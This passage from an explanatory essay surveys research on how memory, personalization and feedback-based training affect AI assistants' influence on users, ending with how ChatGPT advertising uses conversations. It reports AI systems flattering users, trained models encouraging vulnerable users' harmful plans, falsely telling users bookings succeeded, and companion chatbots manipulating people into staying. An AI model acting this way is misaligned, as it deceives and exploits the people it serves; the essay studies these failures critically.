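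The study came closest to measuring influence after the fifth conversation, when participants had to list unusual uses for a household object and the model offered suggestions, some of them impossible. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. People whose model had personal data accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group did accept about half a plausible suggestion more, on average (P = 0.03). But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and accepting a good suggestion is not a sign of manipulation.

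The survey group accepted about 0.3 more plausible suggestions than the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant and was not far from the memory group's figure. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that five days of memory give a model more influence than a good questionnaire does. It is weaker evidence about months of memory, because the researchers assigned the topics and participants had no urgent personal stake in them, such as rent coming due. The researchers also did not test whether a model can exploit knowing that a user has had a bad night.

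### Trust from past advice

Trusting an adviser with a good record is usually sensible. If the assistant was right about which card to pay off first, the borrower has some reason to trust its advice on loans. But its record is evidence only of how competent it has been, so she can't use it to judge whether a lender has since started paying for recommendations.

In the five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, participants' ratings of the model's competence and usefulness rose steadily, by about 0.14 points per day, whatever information the model had about them. Participants also said they were increasingly willing to act on its advice. Repeated use was enough to produce these increases without personal data.

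At first, personalization even seemed to reduce this willingness. After the first conversation, people in the memory group were 0.34 points less willing than the control group to take the model's advice, and people in the survey group were 0.39 points less willing. The researchers suggest that a model may seem presumptuous if it appears to know someone it has just met. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that both personalized models also had instructions about how to personalize, which may have made their advice less appealing. The study's estimates imply that by the fifth day the gap had narrowed to about 0.26 points for the memory group and 0.19 for the survey group.

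Higher ratings could just mean that people were learning how useful the model was. Trust becomes dangerous if it leads them to accept advice they would otherwise have rejected. The task with impossible suggestions doesn't show whether this happened, because everyone who took it had already used a model for five days and there was no group of newcomers for comparison.

People may not need long acquaintance with an assistant to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following advice about health, careers and relationships after a single 20-minute conversation. They also cite Landes and colleagues (2026), who found that people seldom adopted an AI system's moral advice when it was badly justified. The first result leaves less room for long acquaintance to make people more likely to follow advice, and the second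 suggests that people still judge the reasons they are given.

Long use might also lead people to seek fewer second opinions. After five days, participants in the control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. The survey group showed no such decline for friends and experts. The researchers suggest that a model with memory feels more like a human adviser and so replaces one more easily. However, comfort also fell in the control group, whose model remembered nothing. Every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

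### Attachment

Someone attached to a chatbot might follow its suggestions to please it, or avoid questioning them for fear of spoiling the relationship. Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial over repeated conversations that bears on how such attachment forms. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the trial varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user and, as a secondary question, whether it could read earlier chats.

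Relationship-seeking behaviour had some effect on attachment. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI systems in general are conscious, but it did not make the chatbot more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health. A chatbot's behaviour may therefore affect attachment more than its memory does. Akbulut and colleagues also found that people felt closer to the model each day, but no closer to a model with personal data than to one without it. None of these outcomes shows whether an attached user is easier to persuade.

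Studies of companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance, lasted longer. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

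Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers propose that wanting contact leads people to see the chatbot as humanlike, which in turn gives it more effect on their lives. But they couldn't randomly assign people to want contact, so other differences between people may explain the pattern. Their main measure of impact also ignored direction, so a large benefit and a large harm received the same score. They asked about relationships and did not test whether Replika could change a decision.

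Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, surveyed 303 people who already used AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants saw the new chatbot more like they saw their own companion, and their view of their companion strongly predicted their view of the new chatbot. If people can come to see a new chatbot much as they see their companion after three short conversations, some of their attachment probably comes from their expectations rather than from a long shared history. This study, too, measured perceptions and attachment, not persuasion.

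### Small nudges and feedback

Feedback could make a poor profile useful. In the earlier two-group example, the best generic message moved opinion by 8 points, and tailoring beat it only if the persuader put more than 62.5% of people in the right group. Suppose a user's reaction to one suggestion points to the right group 60% of the time, which is below that threshold. If the assistant instead goes by the majority of five reactions, it is right 68% of the time and moves opinion by an average of 8.2 points. With 21 reactions, it is right 83% of the time and the average rises to 8.8 points, which captures just over half of the possible gain over the generic message.

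This assumes that each reaction gives independent evidence, that the user doesn't change, and that the system can observe and store what she does. A saved note could be as harmless as "User prefers to see monthly costs", which would help the assistant explain a loan and also help a lender sell one.

The effects of repeated conversations can also add up even if the assistant learns nothing about the user. Suppose one conversation a month moves a user by 8 points, and 40% of the effect survives until the next. If each conversation adds as much as the first, the total effect is 8 points, then 11.2, then 12.5, and it levels off at 8/(1 − 0.4), or 13.3. The assumption of equal gains is generous, because people presumably respond less to an argument they have already heard. A generic assistant could produce the same build-up if it pushed in the same direction each time.

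*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides data that could help test how influence changes over repeated conversations. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four weekly ten-turn conversations with one of four language models. Each participant discussed the same topic every week, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation. Afterwards, participants rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how human the model seemed. They also said how much of a hypothetical €100 they would give to a relevant charity rather than keep.

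The paper describes the data and reports no results on persuasion. Because participants also rated their trust in language models before every conversation, other researchers could check whether trust in one week predicts a change of opinion in the next. That would address the question about trust more directly than anything in the companion studies. Any link they found would still be only a correlation, since the paper describes no control group that went without the conversations.

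The data have other limits as a test of long acquaintance. The paper mentions no memory that carried over between sessions, so participants may have got to know a model that started afresh each week. The models also had instructions to point out fallacies in users' arguments and never let users change the subject, which few everyday assistants do. The 770 participants came from 2,644 people who had registered, and those who stayed for all four weeks may have been more patient with chatbots, or more open to them, than those who left.

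### What memory does to the model's answers

Memory has a clearer effect on models than on people. It can make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's whole conversation history or a short memory profile distilled from it, and asked them for advice about ten personal conflicts.

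The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case its users had decided that the person did. Jain and colleagues counted an answer as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done anything wrong. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters about 82% of the time. The table shows changes in percentage points.

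| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

By this estimate, a memory profile raised Gemini's share of sycophantic answers from 30% to about 75%. The increase doesn't seem to come from a more accurate picture of the student. Students rated how well two of the models had inferred their personality, and these ratings had no significant relationship with sycophancy. Adding conversations that contained nothing about the student also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suggest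 that such instructions may matter more than the information itself.

A model can flatter anyone, but it has to know something about a person to explain politics from that person's point of view. The students rated how closely the models' explanations of policies on topics such as immigration and taxes matched their own views. Access to the conversation history made no significant difference on average, but explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had inferred those views correctly. When the inference was very accurate, the match was between a quarter and half a point better on a four-point scale than when the model had inferred nothing.

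#### How a correction disappears

Suppose the borrower once said that one loan is always cheaper than several card debts, and the assistant explained that it depends on the rate and the length of the loan. A memory system might then save only "User believes that combining debts saves money." Months later, the assistant's notes would contain her mistake but not the correction.

In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this kind of failure with a benchmark called MIST. They used a language model to write conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality, and then asked a model a related question with a known answer. The moral questions had answers that most people agreed on. They compared models that saw the whole earlier conversation with models that saw only what one of three commercial memory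 systems had saved from it.

They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without context but answered with the user's mistake when given context. The results for GPT-5.2 were as follows.

| What the model saw | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Notes from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
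| Notes from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The notes made the model much more sycophantic about moral questions but only slightly more about facts. Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to extraction, the step in which a memory system selects statements to save. With Mem0, which saves mainly what the user said, sycophancy barely changed when the assistant had argued against the user's misconception in the earlier conversation, but it fell from 42.1% to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake.

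The way the software presents the notes also matters. With a minimal prompt, replacing the whole conversation with saved notes raised sycophancy on moral questions from 12.6% to 27.7%. Presenting the whole conversation as if it were a set of memories raised it to 21.4%, so extracting notes is a large part of the problem but not all of it.

Designers can also reduce this problem. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with short summaries that included both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and accuracy on a separate memory test rose slightly. The summaries might work less well over a year, because the researchers' system had no way to reconcile a new summary with an old one that contradicted it.

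These conversations were artificial, each written around a misconception, so the percentages don't measure how often memory misleads a model in ordinary use. But they show how much weight a model can give to a short note. Notes could also help when the user had been right. On moral questions that a model had first got wrong, notes from Mem0 or MemOS led it to the correct answer about 87% of the time. The model has no independent way to tell a correct note from a mistaken one, or from one planted by an outsider.

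PersistBench, the test by Pulipaka and colleagues that also measured the misuse of irrelevant facts, includes 200 questions that call for a neutral answer, each paired with saved notes about the user's beliefs or identity. The median model of the 18 tested gave a sycophantic answer to about 97% of these questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, did so for 59%. As in the test of irrelevant facts, the researchers had selected combinations of notes and questions that provoked failures, so the results show that nearly every model has this weakness but don't measure how often users encounter it.

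Turning memory off reduced sycophancy substantially, but an assistant without memory can't warn the borrower that her contract ends in June. When Pulipaka and colleagues instead gave the models only notes whose wording closely resembled the question, sycophantic failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the share of cases in which the models failed to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

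### From agreement to influence

An assistant that agrees with its user can have a large effect on what she does, compared with one that gives good advice, even though it doesn't seem to be persuading her of anything. Suppose the borrower already thinks she should take the loan, and the assistant tells her that it sounds sensible. A researcher who measured her opinion before and after would find little change. But a candid assistant would have mentioned that the repayments continue long after her job ends, and she might have decided against the loan.

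Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) in which sycophantic advice about conflicts with other people made users less willing to act considerately or make amends. Memory can make models more sycophantic, so it may also have this effect, but no study here tested both steps in the same people. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether their models' answers affected the students' beliefs, mood or behaviour.

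On Gorin's account, agreeing with users whether or not they are right is manipulation only if it is deliberate, and a model may have learned to do it by accident in training. It is more clearly manipulation if a company knows that agreement keeps people coming back and encourages it for that purpose.

An assistant can also gain influence more slowly, by earning trust. If it has agreed with the borrower for months, she may trust it enough that it, or somebody who pays its owner, can later push her towards something she didn't want. The evidence that agreement builds trust is mixed. Jain and colleagues cite Sun and Wang, who found that agreeing with users raised their trust in a chatbot when it was otherwise less friendly. In the experiment on flood barriers, however, praise and a warm tone did not make a tailored assistant more persuasive than a plain one. That experiment lasted only one conversation,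 which gave trust little time to grow.

However, an assistant that always agrees is useful to a lender only while the borrower already leans towards the loan. If she leans against it, the assistant has to disagree with her, and she may notice the change. After months of agreement, she might take its objection more seriously, or she might have learned to discount its opinion because it approves of everything.

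An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning people an agreeable or a candid assistant for several weeks, then having both assistants recommend the same overpriced loan. The task with impossible suggestions came closest to such a test, but Akbulut and colleagues varied the information the model had about people, not how readily it agreed with them.

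## How training can lead an assistant to exploit what it knows

An assistant can learn to exploit its users' weaknesses even if nobody at the company wants it to. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, software scores them, and each update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score, called the reward, can be based on ratings from paid raters or other models, or on whether users press a thumbs-up button, stay longer or come back the next day. Companies also benefit financially from longer and more frequent visits, which can bring in subscriptions and advertising revenue. If reassuring a worried user earns a higher score than warning her, training will favour reassurance, whether or not it is good for her.

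Let π(*x*) be the reply a model gives to user *x*, and *r*(*x*, π(*x*)) the reward for that reply. Training looks for the policy π, meaning the rule for choosing replies, with the highest average:

average reward = average over *x* of *r*(*x*, π(*x*))

A policy can treat two users differently only if the context contains something that distinguishes them, such as a saved note or an anxious message. Suppose two people ask about the same £5,000 loan. One is financially secure and likes to hear about drawbacks. The other is the borrower, who is anxious and wants to hear that everything will be fine. The table gives invented probabilities that each person would give a thumbs-up to a candid reply and to an encouraging one.

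| Policy | Secure user | Anxious user | Average if half of users are anxious | Average if 2% are anxious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% | 79.2% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 30% | 90% | 60% | 31.2% |
| Candid with secure users, encouraging with anxious ones | 80% | 90% | 85% | 80.2% |

The selective policy scores highest in both cases. A model that can't tell the two kinds of user apart has to treat them alike, and encouraging everyone scores higher than candour only if more than half of users resemble the borrower. If fewer than half do, the secure users' ratings protect her, but only until the model can recognize her.

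However, if anxious users are rare, the model has to recognise them very reliably. Suppose it sorts users correctly 95% of the time, and 20 out of 1,000 are anxious. It will pick out 19 of them, but also 49 secure users by mistake. Encouraging all 68 gains about 10 thumbs-ups from the anxious users and loses about 25 from the others, so candour with everyone scores higher. With these numbers, the selective policy wins only if the model is right more than 98% of the time. A guess at personality from a few messages is far less accurate than that, but anxiety is easy to recognise when a user writes that she can't sleep for worry.

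### Experiments with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would find such a policy by itself. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the best-rated as good and the worst-rated as bad, and trained the model on both.

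They used four settings and at first assumed that every user would reward harmful behaviour:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted approval for things like drug use, violence or theft. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the software that made the bookings always failed, but users couldn't see this. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
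- Some users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying smoking. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever opinion the question implied, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Google's Gemma-2 models also developed it. The largest of these has 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

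Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated patients independent people who preferred sound advice. The descriptions of the rest suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of patients were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising the others properly, and the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. It also appeared when the descriptions did not call the vulnerable patients gullible, so the model could evidently learn from other cues.

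Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. The researchers made examples from standard safety training up to 75% of the data, but this barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. They also used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking service the model stopped lying and instead discouraged people from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

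Standard tests would have missed much of the problem. Training on exploitable feedback often left scores for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when only 2% of patients were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test without vulnerable users can't show how a model treats them. Adding safety examples improved the scores of models that still gave harmful advice.

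The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply. It is therefore not enough to determine whether the manipulation was deliberate in the sense that some philosophers require.

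The study's main weakness is its simulated users. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful replies, so the results show how such feedback affects a model in training but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues answer that a few such users would be enough for a model to learn harmful behavior. That is true if the model can recognize them as easily as it could in the simulation, where each patient came with a description of their character. Recognizing them among real users is harder, although a saved profile would make it easier.

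The study also gives a reason to worry more about feedback from users than from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will score its reply, so training can only teach it tricks that work on raters in general. A user's rating comes from the same person whose messages and saved notes are in the context, so training can link that user's particular weaknesses to the replies that earned their approval.

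### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A real product showed part of this pattern in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

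The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive reaction from users. Users' approval was a poor safeguard, because a trial that measures approval will favour a model that has learned to win it. In the loan example, the selective policy would score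 higher than candour in such a trial, and the average would hide which users had received the bad advice.

OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a release. Its account is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a widely used assistant more sycophantic, though OpenAI was describing its own product and attributed the sycophancy to a combination of changes. The account doesn't show that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable users, and OpenAI reported no comparison between kinds of user.

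### Replies that keep people talking

Companion apps have a particularly strong reason to reward time spent, since many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what these apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers ran this test 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies by hand.

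| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps was 37.4%. (The 2025 working paper's abstract gives 43%, and the summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) gives over a third.) The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, or described it physically holding the user back.

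To test whether these tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left, they sent 3.6 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Four other tactics, including guilt and pressure to answer, also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell.

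Curiosity explained much of the effect of the unfinished remark, while more forceful replies angered people, who wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not keep people in the conversation. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of users repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that rewarded its assistant for messages users sent after saying goodbye would count these objections as engagement.

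It might not find out from complaints either. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm and 46 for a neutral farewell. The unfinished remark, which was the most effective tactic, averaged 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. Suspicion offers some protection, since the Institute's summary reports that people who sensed an intent to manipulate were less inclined to stay out of curiosity.

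None of this required personal data. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the apps knew almost nothing about the user. In another experiment, the unfinished remark worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15. A profile could help an app choose a more effective remark, such as one to the borrower about her rent, but the researchers did not test this.

The study also can't show that training produced the replies. They might have come from instructions the companies wrote, from stories in the models' training data, or from the characters themselves, many of which users had created. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies, and De Freitas and colleagues take this as a sign that a company's aims affect its chatbot's behaviour. This is plausible, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many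 ways.

### When the system changes what people want

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that users come to regret, but an assistant can also raise long-term satisfaction by changing what satisfies people.

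Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let θ*ₜ* stand for everything that affects a person's judgement at time *t*, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let *R*(*aₜ*; θ*ₜ*) be how that person rates the system's action *aₜ*. A system that learns from ratings as they come in maximizes

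*R*(*a*₀; θ₀) + *R*(*a*₁; θ₁) + *R*(*a*₂; θ₂) + …

The system's actions can change the person's preferences, θ, so it can raise the total either by satisfying those preferences or by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and he rates the first at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates the next two at +100 each. The total after three steps is +100, so the best policy by total rating is to keep showing them. Bob ends up sincerely satisfied, so surveying him at the end would reveal no problem. Carroll and colleagues also prove a result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. In these cases, a system will have an incentive to cause the change if it leads to higher average ratings in the long run and the system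 plans far enough ahead.

Making a system plan less far ahead rules out slow kinds of influence, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the system also stops accounting for delayed costs. Clickbait, for example, gets good ratings at first but destroys trust later, so a system that considers only the next step is the most likely to use it.

Judging everything by the person's original preferences, θ₀, does not solve the problem either. It would protect Bob only if the system learned his preferences before he saw any conspiracy theories. If it learned them afterwards, it would keep him a conspiracy theorist and pull him back if he changed his mind. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that judged by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

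Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

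The borrower's case could be just as hard to judge. Suppose she tells her assistant in March that she wants to be out of debt by Christmas. The assistant could help her budget, which is unpleasant, or gradually persuade her that everybody owes money. By December she might sincerely give a higher rating to an assistant that had persuaded her. Its notes would contain both her original goal and a record of which remarks had made her worry less. But a good friend might also tell her to worry less about debt, and we couldn't tell the friend's advice from the assistant's by ratings alone.

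### Models that are given only a goal

Training can reward a result without specifying how to get it. The Google DeepMind study that King presented, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), offers some evidence of what a model does when it has a goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, a choice between two fictitious investment funds or a choice between two fictitious dietary supplements.

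A third of participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns while it argued for one option. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

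The researchers used another model to look for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. The tested model used at least one in 30.3% of replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a goal. It therefore used some manipulative tactics without being told to, but how much the goal contributed is unclear because every version of the model had one. The goal also came from a prompt, so the study doesn't show that training would create one.

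Using the tactics more than three times as often did not make the model reliably more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed more people's beliefs than the cards did, and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened opinions people already leaned towards more often than the version given only a goal, but it was no better at reversing opinions or getting people to invest their bonus. On supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the other version did. The version given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

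One possible reason is that some tactics work better than others. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not assign tactics at random or correct for the number of comparisons. The model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little.

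Ordinary argument may also account for most of the persuasion. About 70% of replies contained none of the eight tactics even when the model was instructed to use them, and both versions could give reasons for the option they favoured. This would fit what Hackenburg and colleagues found, that models persuaded people best when they concentrated on facts. Counting tactics also gives a clumsy threat the same weight as a well-timed one.

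Participants in India also responded differently from those in Britain and the United States on most measures. A low rate of manipulative tactics in one country or on one subject therefore doesn't show that a model will have little influence elsewhere.

Because the experiment did not vary what the model knew about participants, it can't show whether a profile would make these tactics more effective. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people to future research.

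## How advertising in assistants uses conversations and memory

Advertising gives the company behind an assistant a direct financial reason to use the information the assistant has about people. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2024 that he thought of ads as "a last resort", according to Hindustan Times' *Last resort to reality* (2026). OpenAI announced ads in January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) and started testing them in the United States on 9 February. By the end of August, ChatGPT ads had reached more than 40 countries and were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Only adults on the free plan or the Go plan, which costs $8 a month in the US, see the ads.

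### From a question to an ad

Two OpenAI engineers, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described OpenAI's advertising system in an October 2026 post called *Building advertising for the way people use AI*. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* retells one of the post's examples. A user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite National Park, then about a shoe brand's new products. A language model called the orchestrator connects the two questions, though the user hasn't, and writes a search query such as "shoes appropriate for hiking trip".

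The software uses this query to find candidate ads. Advertisers supply the headline, text, image and landing page, and "context hints" that describe conversations where their product might be relevant. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* tells advertisers that these hints guide the matching but don't guarantee that an ad will appear in a particular conversation. The system then filters and scores the candidates and enters the best ones in an auction. It can also show no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome".

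OpenAI says it keeps ads away from conversations about users' health, mental health or politics, and it uses machine learning models to enforce this. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* reports that OpenAI allows no ads when people discuss their own mental illness but may allow one when they are learning about mental illness in general, so the models have to tell the two apart. The borrower's message about her rent would be hard to classify because she mentioned in passing that she couldn't sleep.

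OpenAI calls its auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In a common version of this design, each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the software scores each bid by multiplying it by the estimated chance that the user will click. The advertiser with the highest score wins and pays just enough per click to match the runner-up's score. The figures below are invented.

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Chance of a click | Score |
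|---|---|---|---|
| Large shoe brand | $5 | 1% | 5 cents |
| Small shoe brand | $3 | 2% | 6 cents |
| Large shoe brand, if past chats show that the user likes it | $5 | 2.4% | 12 cents |

Without the past chats, the small brand wins and pays $2.50 per click, which earns OpenAI an average of 5 cents each time it shows the ad. With the chats, the large brand wins and also pays $2.50 per click, but OpenAI earns an average of 6 cents because the user is more likely to click. The personal data changes which ad the user sees and raises OpenAI's revenue by a fifth, even though the ads themselves stay the same.

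OpenAI's measure of relevance is broader than the chance of a click. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for its ads, told AdExchanger that the orchestrator first checks whether an ad would be useful to the user and only then considers its value to the advertiser. It wouldn't offer a rental car to someone who plans to drive their own, for example. But Awan also said the system predicts clicks and purchases. These are imperfect signs of usefulness, since a worried borrower might be very likely to click on an ad for an expensive loan.

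The winning ad appears below the answer with a label. *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop*, an analysis of mobile traffic by the independent researcher Buchodi, found that OpenAI's servers send the ad while the model is still replying, as a separate item in the same stream of data. If the user taps the ad, the link passes an encrypted code to the seller's website, where tracking software can keep it for 30 days and return it to OpenAI when the user looks at a product.

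OpenAI also helps sellers connect purchases to ads when the code is not enough. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT advertisers face 10 days to opt out of automatic advanced matching* (2026), from 17 August 2026 it switched on by default a feature that uses customer details from forms on sellers' websites. The software first hashes the details, turning an email address, for example, into a string of characters that is always the same for that address. Two companies can then check whether they have the same customer without exchanging the readable address.

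Advertisers receive only totals, such as views, clicks and purchases. They don't see the conversation or the orchestrator's query, and OpenAI's Vijaye Raji told Adweek that they shouldn't expect to. OpenAI therefore learns far more from each ad than the advertiser does. It can also collect purchase data from thousands of sellers.

### Which data can select an ad

The rules for using conversations and memory in ads depend on the date and the country. For the American test in February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads as information used to choose ads. Users could turn personalization off, and Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* describes a separate switch for the use of past conversations and memory. In October, Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that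 its ads are for the good of humanity* still described personalization as on unless users switched it off.

OpenAI set different rules for Europe. Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe* reports that under the privacy policy OpenAI published for the European Union on 14 August, it would ask for consent before personalizing ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026) describes a similar choice, to be offered before personalized ads begin. That article probably describes the European rules, because it dates from 31 August, when ads were arriving in Europe, and the American test had already used past chats for months.

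| Data | Personalization on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Used | Used |
| General location and device type | Used | Used |
| Past chats and memory | Some "nonsensitive" information | Not used |
| Past interactions with ads | Used | Not used |

Personalization can make an ad appear in a conversation unrelated to the one that prompted it. In one of Awan's examples, a user who has talked about hiking shoes sees a discount on them days later, while asking for help with a work email. The borrower could see an offer of credit while working on her CV if OpenAI's software treated her card debts as nonsensitive and the company's rules for financial advertisers allowed the ad.

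Around late August 2026, OpenAI added another source of data, which it calls custom audiences. An advertiser uploads a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, and OpenAI matches them to ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that advertisers can aim ads at the people on a list, exclude them or adjust bids for them. Advertisers can't see who matched or pick out individuals.

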